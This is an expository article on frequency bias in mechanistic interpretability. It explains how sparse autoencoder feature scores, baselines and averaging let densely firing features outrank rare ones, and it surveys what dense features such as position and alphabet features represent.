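# Frequency bias in feature attribution and why common features swamp rare ones

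## Sparse features, firing frequency and attribution

Frequency bias is a possible fault in the methods of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network's internal workings relate to its behaviour. With these methods, a researcher splits a language model's internal activity into a very large number of parts called features, scores each feature for its contribution to some behaviour, and then studies the few with the highest scores. Some features are active on nearly half of all text, and others on about one word in a million. If the score rises with how often a feature is active, common features fill the top of the list, and a rare feature that drove the behaviour may rank hundreds of places lower.

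### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and in parts of the model each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Explaining the model by finding out what each neuron responds to works badly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing that it is active.

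The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons, in which red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2). The directions are 120 degrees apart, and each neuron helps represent more than one colour. This causes interference, meaning that the presence of one colour disturbs the reading of the others. Interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, so a model can represent extra concepts this way if they are rare.

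Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The standard measurements may also overstate it. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), most of the neurons that fire for both a financial bank and a river bank respond to the word form "bank" rather than to two separate concepts. However, a shared word form cannot explain a neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers have largely moved from neurons to other units of analysis.

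The most common tool for finding those units is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into one number per feature:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector for feature $i$, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature is active, or fires, when the result is above zero. The second half, the decoder, puts the activation vector back together:

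$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, which is what the feature writes into the model when it fires, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Training looks for the weights that minimise the following quantity, averaged over tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

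In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

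In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a hard rule that keeps the $k$ largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. They used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both the penalty and the rule constrain the features active on each token. Neither prevents a feature from being active on every token, so a dictionary can be sparse on every token and still contain features that are almost always on.

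A transcoder has the same sparse middle, but it predicts the output of a layer's block of neurons from the block's input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which also helps predict the outputs of all later layers. Because the transcoder's features stand in for the neurons' computation, researchers can trace how one feature feeds into another.

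### How often a feature fires

A feature's density is the share of tokens in a reference corpus on which it has a nonzero activation. Density varies enormously across features.

| Density | Firings in a million tokens | Average firings in a 1,000-token article |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of tokens | 400,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 1,000 | 1 |
| One token in a million | 1 | 0.001 |

Real dictionaries cover this whole range. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and report that a substantial fraction of SAE features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many of these track something real, such as position in a sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a feature that raises or lowers the scores of tokens beginning with R fires on 16% of tokens, while a narrower feature for tokens beginning with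 "Br" fires on 0.6%.

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined in detail belongs near the middle row. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the feature's density was at most about 0.16%. Rarity alone does not show that a feature matters. In one of their dictionaries, feature densities formed two clusters, around one token in 100,000 and one in ten million. When they checked informally, they could interpret almost all the features in the more common cluster and almost none in the rarer one, and they took the rarer cluster to be an artefact of SAE training.

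The densities of all the features in a dictionary add up to L0, the average number of features active on a token. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, about 12 million features were alive, meaning they fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. L0 was below 300, so the average live feature had a density below one in 40,000. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens fires at least 16,000 times as often as the average live feature.

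### Attribution and its checks

A feature can be active without having any influence on what the model writes next. Attribution is an estimate of that influence. The researcher first picks a number $m$ that summarises the output, often the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. (A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.) The attribution of feature $i$ is then

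$$\left(f_i - f_i^{\text{base}}\right) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

The first factor is the difference between the feature's activation and its baseline value, usually zero or its average. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation changes. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, a baseline of zero and a gradient of 0.2. Its attribution is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, meaning the feature raised the logit difference by an estimated 0.6. A feature with a gradient of zero has an attribution of zero, however strongly it fires.

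Attribution takes little compute because one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every feature. But it is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate where the model's response is nonlinear.

Researchers can check the estimate by ablation, which means setting the feature to its baseline value, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring how much $m$ changes. This takes a separate run for every active feature at every position, so Templeton and colleagues often filtered features by attribution first and ablated only those that passed. In their case studies, however, they ablated every active feature and found a correlation of 0.8 between attribution and ablation effects.

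One of those case studies shows how much the choice of score can matter. The prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and $m$ was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. By activation strength, the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th, so a researcher who read only the fifty most active features would have missed the steps by which the model got from the player to the state. The top ten features by ablation included three of the ten most active features and eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. It also concerns how strongly features fire on one prompt, not how often they fire across a corpus.

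In steering, the opposite of ablation, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, typically on a text where the feature was inactive, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on code functions that add numbers. When they held it at five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3. This shows that the feature can change the answer, but ablation is needed to test whether it does so in an unmodified run.

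### Where the scores are used, and what is in doubt

Researchers rely on feature scores for three jobs. One is ranking the features on a single prompt, as in the Kobe Bryant case.

Another is building a circuit, a map of how features act on one another to produce an output. Ameisen and colleagues draw this map as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them, which is again the attribution formula with a baseline of zero. About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning step therefore keeps only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output, and nobody examines the features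 it removes. At the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The last use is contrastive comparison, which ranks features by how much they differ between two sets of texts, completions or models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe an earlier OpenAI procedure that compares a model before and after a problematic round of further training. It begins by selecting the features whose activations differ most between the two versions. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to study texts themselves, and traces how successive OpenAI models changed. It also finds a quirk in the training data of the language model Tulu 3, where maths prompts in a special format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct".

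All three jobs end in a shortlist of features, which frequency bias can affect. Frequency bias is the tendency of a score to rank a feature higher because it fires more often, rather than because it has more effect when it fires. A researcher can test for it by taking a common feature and a rare one with the same measured effect per firing and checking whether the score differs between them. Another test is to ablate the top-ranked features on the tokens where they are active and compare the effects with those of lower-ranked features.

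A common feature can deserve its high rank. A feature with a small effect on 40% of tokens may well do more for a model's overall performance than one with a large effect on a handful. The common feature belongs at the top of a ranking meant to show what the model depends on across a whole corpus, but it may be clutter when someone wants to know why the model gave one particular dangerous answer. The ranking also depends heavily on how the score averages over tokens and which baseline value it uses.

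Templeton and colleagues found this sort of clutter when they searched for features by activation alone. The most active features on a prompt often had to do with syntax or punctuation instead of the concept they were looking for. With images, a group of features unrelated to the content fired strongly on many different pictures, so they discarded any feature that also fired on an unrelated picture. After they removed the features active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge. Common features can evidently crowd a ranking by activation. It is less clear whether they also crowd a ranking by attribution, since the gradient should filter out features that have no effect on the output.

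The scoring formulas show where density can enter a score. Surveys of whole dictionaries measure how much of the total activation common features carry, and ablation and steering test whether highly ranked features have the effects their scores imply. Contrastive comparisons with a known difference between the two sides can test whether a ranking finds that difference. Artificial data allows a cleaner test of the dictionaries because the true features are known in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from features with base firing probabilities between 40% and 0.05%, of which 34 are active on average. Even its rarest feature is set to fire 500 times as often as one that appears once in a million tokens, so the benchmark does not test extremely rare features. Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders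 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that differences in design assumptions, evaluation goals and experimental settings complicate any judgment of how well SAEs work. Density is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on the dictionary and the corpus as well as on the model.

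## Theory: where firing frequency enters a score

Researchers have several ways of combining a feature's effects on individual tokens into a single score. Simple algebra shows which of these scores contain the feature's density as a multiplying factor and which do not contain it.

### Averages over many tokens

Let $e_i(t)$ be the effect of feature $i$ at token $t$, measured by attribution or ablation with a baseline of zero. On a token where the feature is inactive, its activation already equals the baseline, so the effect is zero. If the feature fires on $n_i$ of the $N$ tokens in a corpus, only those $n_i$ tokens add anything to the average:

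$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t e_i(t) \;=\; \frac{n_i}{N}\times\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t:\,f_i(t)>0} e_i(t) \;=\; p_i\,\bar e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's density and $\bar e_i$ is its average effect on the tokens where it fires. The average effect over all tokens therefore equals density times the average effect when active. This identity holds for any model and dictionary.

Suppose feature D fires on 40% of tokens with an effect of 0.01, and feature R fires on one token in 10,000 with an effect of 2. D scores 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, and R scores 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. R has 200 times the effect when active, but D fires 4,000 times as often, so D's score is 20 times as high. R would need an effect of more than 40 per firing to outscore D.

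The same problem also arises in models that use tabular data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model to predict the risk of death from 79 measurements of 14,407 people, and calculated how far each measurement moved the prediction for each person. The standard bar chart averages the size of these effects across people, which merges their magnitude and prevalence into one number. When Lundberg and colleagues plotted each person as a separate dot, they found that many medical tests had large effects on a few people, so a measurement with low average importance could be extremely important for particular individuals.

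Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it does not remove the density factor. If D raised the output by 0.01 on half of the tokens where it fires and lowered it by 0.01 on the other half, its signed average would be zero, but its absolute average would still be 0.004.

The relevant frequency depends on what the researcher averages over. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from the SAE features of Pythia-70M, a small language model. When prompts follow a template, the paper averages a feature's effect at each position across prompts. The score then depends on the share of the task's prompts on which the feature fires at that position, not on its density in general text. A feature for a rare disease is at no disadvantage if every prompt in the dataset mentions the disease. For free text, the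 paper adds up a feature's effects over all positions and then averages over texts, so density matters again, as the expected number of firings per text. In texts of 1,000 tokens, D would score 400 × 0.01 = 4 and R would score 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the same ratio of 20 to 1.

The score that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use is a partial exception. They skip the SAE's encoder and measure how far the model's activation vector points along the feature's direction. This projection is rarely exactly zero, even where the feature is inactive, so the SAE feature's density is no longer a clean factor in the score. But they average over all the tokens in a prompt, which still dilutes an effect that occurs on only a few.

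### Scores on a single prompt

On a single token with a baseline of zero, attribution is activation times gradient, and neither factor depends on the rest of the corpus. If D and R both fire on the token with the effects given above, R's score is 200 times D's. Scores in an attribution graph don't depend on the rest of the corpus either, if every node is one feature at one position. The density factor therefore cannot be the reason if common features still crowd the ranking for a single prompt.

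Common features could swamp rare ones by sheer number, even if none of their scores is too high. The expected number of active features from any group on a token is the sum of their densities, the fractions of tokens on which they fire. A hundred features that each fire on 40% of tokens supply an average of 40 active features per token, as many as 400,000 features that each fire on one token in 10,000. Every list of active features would then contain dozens of entries from the same hundred. Looking for features that recur in the shortlists of many prompts also favors common features, because a feature can only recur where it fires.

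Adding up effects over a long prompt has a similar result. If R fires once in 1,000 tokens and D fires 400 times, their totals are 2 and 4, so D ranks first. A dense feature may also have a large activation on the token being explained, and how much that matters depends on the baseline.

### Zero or the average as baseline

Suppose a dense feature has an activation of 11 on the current token and an average activation of 10, while a rare feature has an activation of 5 and an average of 0.0005. Both have a gradient of 0.05.

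| | Activation | Average activation | Score against zero | Score against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense feature | 11 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Rare feature | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of zero, the dense feature scores more than twice as high as the rare one. When the baseline is each feature's own average activation, the dense feature scores a fifth as high as the rare one. A feature's two scores always differ by the gradient times the average activation, which is 0.5 for the dense feature and 0.000025 for the rare one. Average activation is density times the average activation when active, so a feature's frequency across the corpus can affect its score on a single prompt through the choice of baseline.

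The average baseline does not always push dense features down, however. If the dense feature is inactive on some token, its score there is (0 − 10) × 0.05 = −0.5, which is twice the absolute size of the rare feature's score when it fires. An inactive feature always scores zero against a zero baseline, but a feature that normally fires gets a nonzero score against the average when it is inactive. That score may be useful information, but it can also put inactive features on the list.

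*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into a reference average and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero is therefore the right baseline for measuring what the model would lose if the feature never fired, and the average is the right baseline for explaining why the model behaved differently on this prompt than it usually does. A dense feature that supplies a constant the model always needs will score highly against zero on every prompt. The score is correct, since the model would perform worse without the feature, but it does not explain any particular answer.

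For studies of a narrow task, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours replacing an activation with its average or with one from another input. Both methods keep the information that is constant across the inputs, so researchers can study the task while ignoring things like general grammar processing. Mean ablation, which uses the average, can remove too little. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so the study used zero ablation and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

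A common objection to a zero baseline is that it is arbitrary. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), an activation of zero has no special meaning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason. The objection is weaker for SAE features, where zero means that the feature is off. A rare feature is normally off, but when a feature fires on nearly every token, the later layers almost never receive an input without it.

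Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why an unusual replacement value distorts the result. Ablation can do damage by deletion, which removes information about the input, and by spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that harms the model least. They tested this method on GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences about two people. If Mary and John go shopping together and the sentence breaks off after "Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". For the median attention head or neuron block, the loss from the best constant was 11% of the loss from zero ablation and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.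 Li and Janson did not test SAE features, but their argument suggests that zero ablation inflates the scores of features that are almost always active more than those of rare ones.

Distance from the baseline also affects how well attribution approximates ablation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the approximation is decent only if the gradient stays mostly constant between the baseline and the actual activation. For the dense feature in the table, that range is 11 units with a zero baseline and 1 unit with the average as the baseline. Marks and colleagues reduce the error by summing gradients at ten points within the range.

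A baseline can also come from a second prompt. Marks and colleagues compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and use each feature's activation on one prompt as its baseline on the other. Features with the same activation on both prompts score zero, however common they are. This removes much of the constant background, but it also removes rare features that the two prompts share. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden identifies the components that handle the difference between them but misses any that would respond to both as political leaders.

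### Mean activation, mean gradient and covariance

The effects of averaging and of the baseline fit into one formula. Let $f$ be a feature's activation, $g$ its gradient and $b$ a fixed baseline, and write a bar for an average over tokens. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The average attribution is therefore

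$$\overline{(f-b)\,g} \;=\; (\bar f - b)\,\bar g \;+\; \text{cov}(f,g)$$

With a baseline of zero, this is mean activation times mean gradient, plus a covariance. With a baseline of $\bar f$, only the covariance is left. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a version of this for ablation, averaging over prompts at each position. They measure the change from removing a feature, so their terms have the opposite sign. The gradient $g$ is defined even where the feature is inactive, because it is the rate at which the output would change if one added a little of the feature's direction.

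The relative size of the two terms under a zero baseline follows from the definition of correlation:

$$\frac{|\text{cov}(f,g)|}{|\bar f\,\bar g|} \;=\; |\text{corr}(f,g)| \times \frac{\text{sd}(f)}{|\bar f|} \times \frac{\text{sd}(g)}{|\bar g|}$$

The middle factor depends on density. Suppose a feature with density $p$ is either off or on at a fixed activation $a$. Its mean is $pa$ and its standard deviation is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This ratio is about 1.2 at a density of 40% and about 100 at 0.01%. If the correlation were 0.1 and the gradient's standard deviation equaled its mean, the covariance would be about an eighth of the product of the means for the common feature and ten times that product for the rare one.

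For an on/off feature, the ratio of covariance to product reduces to $g_{\text{on}}/\bar g - 1$, where $g_{\text{on}}$ is the average gradient on the tokens where the feature fires and $\bar g$ is the average over all tokens. Suppose no gradient is negative. If the feature fires on 40% of tokens, those tokens make up a large share of the average $\bar g$, so $g_{\text{on}}$ is at most 2.5 times $\bar g$. If it fires on one token in 10,000, $\bar g$ is averaged almost entirely over tokens where the feature is off, and $g_{\text{on}}$ can be up to 10,000 times $\bar g$.

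The features D and R from above illustrate this once each has an activation and two gradients.

| | D | R |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 0.01% |
| Activation when on | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient when on | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Gradient when off | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Mean activation × mean gradient | 0.0028 | 0.0000004 |
| Covariance | 0.0012 | 0.0001996 |
| Average attribution against zero | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

The covariance supplies 30% of D's score and 99.8% of R's. A researcher who multiplied average activation by average gradient to save computation would get D's score roughly right but miss almost all of R's. The numbers for D and R are invented, but Guo and colleagues estimate that the covariance was the larger term for 17% to 52% of the feature-task pairs they selected, depending on the model.

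In the table, measuring against the average shrinks D's lead from a factor of 20 to a factor of 6, because only the covariance then counts. Some lead remains because the covariance of an on/off feature is itself proportional to $p(1-p)$. Subtracting the average removes a feature's constant part, but averaging over tokens where the feature is off still dilutes its score.

Rare features also have noisier averages. If every firing has the same effect and tokens are independent, the relative standard error of the average is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(pN)}$. Reducing it to 10% takes about 150 tokens for D and about a million for R. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, R fires once on average. There is a 37% chance that it does not fire at all and scores zero, and if it fires three times, it scores three times its true value. Real text makes this worse, since a rare word tends to appear several times in one document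 and not at all in the next thousand. The rare features that reach the top of a ranking may be there partly by luck.

### Four entry points

Frequency can therefore affect a shortlist at four separate steps, two of which lie outside the score itself.

| Step | How frequency enters | What can happen to a rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary training | Reconstruction errors count in proportion to how often a concept occurs | The dictionary contains no feature for the concept |
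| Averaging | Density multiplies the effect per firing | It gets a small and noisy score |
| Baseline | A score against zero includes the feature's usual activation | Dense features outrank it even on a single prompt |
| Cut | The researcher keeps only the top scores | Nobody looks at it |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the effect of training. They assume that each dictionary feature serves only one concept and that concepts do not overlap in activation space, which real dictionaries violate to some extent. The expected training loss is then

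$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of concept $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that concept when the dictionary spends $n_i$ features on it. In the simplest case, a concept costs 1 without a feature and a smaller amount $\lambda$ with one. Adding the feature saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of $N$ features covers the $N$ most common concepts and nothing else. A concept's effect on the model's output appears nowhere in this sum. If a rare concept misses out at this stage, no later change to the score can bring it back.

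A bigger dictionary may find fewer new concepts than expected. Some concepts vary continuously, like the points on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by splitting such a concept among more and more features. When Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where the most common concept behaved like this, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. Each extra feature fires less often than the concept it belongs to, so a low-density feature can still belong to a common concept. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs have this problem. It did not appear when they trained SAEs on artificial data that also varied in distance from the centre, because the loss levelled off early.

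The final cutoff removes lower-scoring features entirely. If a hundred dense features score 0.004 each, a top-100 list omits R, and the reader cannot tell whether R ranked 101st or last. Marks and colleagues instead keep every node above a threshold. For one grammar task, they set a high threshold so that people could label the resulting circuit by hand. It had 86 nodes and recovered 21% of the model's performance.

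A ranking can also be reasonable overall but bad at the top, which is the only part kept after a cutoff. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked SAE features in ten models by how much the loss rose when each was set to zero. They then trained more SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and checked whether the features recurred. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur. But in five of the models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features failed to recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

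Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are enormous values that these models produce in a few dimensions on a few tokens. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. Each SAE reconstructs this direction from a different group of features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the output, so the feature gets a high score. Such features make up about 1% of the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

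The score is an average over tokens, so density may add to the problem, but the mechanism does not depend on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect is milder, the features that rebuild the dominant direction fire almost exclusively at the first position of a text, so a filter that removes features with a density above 10% would leave them in the ranking.

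## What the most frequent features represent

To tell whether a dense feature at the top of a ranking is clutter or part of the explanation, a researcher has to know what it represents. There were early signs that dense features were not just noise or the result of faulty optimisation, though researchers suspected both. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, Brian Chen and Josh Batson recall that they and their colleagues often took features active on a large share of tokens for uninterpretable noise or background activation. Researchers also suspected that optimisation had gone wrong and left a few features active almost all the time. But in 2024, Gao and colleagues looked at the densest features of several SAEs they had trained on GPT-2 small and found that the same ones kept recurring, including two that tracked position in the text.

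### Removing the dense part of the activations

Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training produces dense features regardless of the data. If it does, removing the part of the activations that the dense features represent should lead a new SAE to learn dense features in what remains. They trained an SAE on a billion tokens at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and took the directions of all its dense features. They then removed from every activation vector the component lying in the subspace spanned by those directions, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense features.

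A new SAE trained with the dense subspace removed learned virtually no dense features, while the control SAE still learned many. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not eliminate dense features, since their number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

So the density comes from a small part of the model's activations. The experiment does not show that the model uses this part for anything, or that each dense feature represents one meaningful quantity within it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a related workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points recovered the same dense subspace but divided it into different features. This is a reason to doubt that each feature represents one meaningful quantity. The dense features were also unusually similar in direction to the SAE's constant,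 $b_{\text{dec}}$, which suggests that some of them mainly adjust the amount of something that is always present.

### Opposite pairs

Most of the densest features come in twos that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score, which compares both the encoder vector $w_i$ and the direction $d_i$ of a feature with those of every other feature:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\text{sim}(w_i, w_j)\times \text{sim}(d_i, d_j)$$

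Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If a feature's two similarities to its partner are both −0.95, the score is their product, about 0.90. Two near-copies of one feature would also score highly, but the SAEs contained none, so the score approached 1 only where both similarities were close to −1.

Most features with a density above 30% scored over 0.9. The score rose with density in every SAE tested, across two SAE designs and two models, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. According to the workshop paper, the two features in a pair never fire on the same token. Each pair therefore describes one line in activation space, with one feature for each direction.

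### Why a nonnegative code produces pairs

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the pairs from the training objective alone. For example, a quantity could vary along one line in activation space and take the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so a single feature can only move the reconstruction in one direction from the SAE's constant.

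With one feature, the constant has to be 0. The feature fires on the 80% of tokens where the value is above 0, and its average activation is 2. With two features pointing in opposite directions, the constant can be 2. One feature then fires on the values 3 and 4, the other fires on 0 and 1, and neither fires on 2. Each feature fires on 40% of tokens. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the average total activation drops to 1.2, so the sparsity penalty is 40% lower.

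The penalty here is proportional to the average distance between the value and the constant, which is smallest when the constant is the median. If the value is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, as it is for any concept that is usually absent, the median is that minimum. No values lie below it, so one feature is enough. If the value is above its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median is also above the minimum, and the best code uses a pair of features. For example, suppose the value were 0 on 60% of tokens and 1, 2, 3 or 4 on 10% each. A single feature would have an average activation of 1.0. Raising the constant to 1 and adding a second feature would increase the total average activation to 1.2.

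Dorrell proves that a cluster of extreme values does not get a third feature of its own, because dividing activation among features that point the same way leaves the total unchanged. In a simulation with ten features available for one such quantity, only two ended up active, and their activations matched the predicted form.

The proof covers a single dimension, a small penalty on total activation and the best possible encoder. TopK SAEs also contain pairs but have no such penalty, so their pairs need a slightly different explanation. Probably a constant near the middle lets the SAE skip the feature with little error on tokens where the value is close to average. The theory also implies that neither member of a pair should fire on more than half of tokens. Dorrell takes this to match the densities of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues describe, but Sun and colleagues also cite earlier studies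 with features above 50%, which a pair centred on the median would not produce.

If activations can be negative, one feature can cover both ends of the line and its partner becomes redundant. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE of this kind, which selects activations by absolute size and keeps their signs. In the paper's example, sentences differ only in the word "man" or "woman", and a single feature represents both concepts by changing sign. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an artificial case with $k$ pairs of opposite concepts that never occur together, where an ordinary SAE needs $2k$ features and a signed one needs $k$. Dorrell notes that the dense pairs disappeared when SAEs trained on real activations used a rule that allows negative activations.

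A feature's density therefore depends partly on the activation rule. In the example with five equally common values, an ordinary SAE has two features that each fire on 40% of tokens, while a signed SAE has one that fires on 80%. A filter that discarded features with densities above 50% would keep the two ordinary features and delete the signed one, although the pair carries the same information as the single feature.

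### Six classes of dense features

To find out what the dense features track, Sun and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. They sorted the dense features into six classes and wrote an automated test for each class.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in absolute value |
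| Context-binding | Share of changed completions that move the intended way under steering | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the logits | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens a feature raises most, or lowers most, that begin with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well a token's part of speech predicts firing, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Above 0.75 |
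| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

Position features are the easiest to understand. A model must track its position in a sentence to predict a full stop, so position matters on every token and one would expect a dense representation. In a test on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, features for position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while features for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph feature did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted purely for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries. However, sentence and paragraph features were hard to separate because full stops and line breaks tend to occur together.

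Context-binding features seem to have no fixed meaning. They appear in the middle layers and fire on long unbroken stretches of text. In one text, a layer-12 pair divided the tokens into facts about a casino and a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether these features influence what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text three times, once without steering and once with steering towards each member of the pair. A second language model judged whether each continuation resembled the passages where the first member had fired, those where the second had fired, or neither clearly. For one layer-13 pair, 81.5% of the judgements that changed under steering changed in the intended direction, compared with the roughly half expected if steering had no systematic effect.

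The judge's verdicts depended heavily on the comparison passages. For eleven high-scoring pairs, it called 2–5% of continuations unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. The features may act as slots for whatever topic is current. They may also represent a general property too abstract for the judge to name, which the researchers say they cannot easily rule out. Either way, a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong on the next prompt.

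Nullspace features write into directions that have almost no direct effect on any logit. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all features met the cutoff for this class, but 75% of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of the layer's dense features. Some nullspace features control how certain the model is. Before Gemma computes its logits, a normalisation step rescales the activation vector to a standard size, so a large component in such a direction shrinks everything else. The logits then move closer together, and the model spreads its probability over more tokens. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such pair of features, the entropy of the model's predictions fell, meaning the model became more certain. The effect was much weaker when they held the scaling factor fixed. Other nullspace features barely changed the entropy, and their role is unknown.

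Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens that share a first letter. Layer 25 had 114 of them, and 21 were dense. Those 21 were about a fifth of the layer's dense features, which implies that about 105 of the dictionary's 16,000 features were dense. Alphabet features were dense only in this last layer, just before the model chooses a token.

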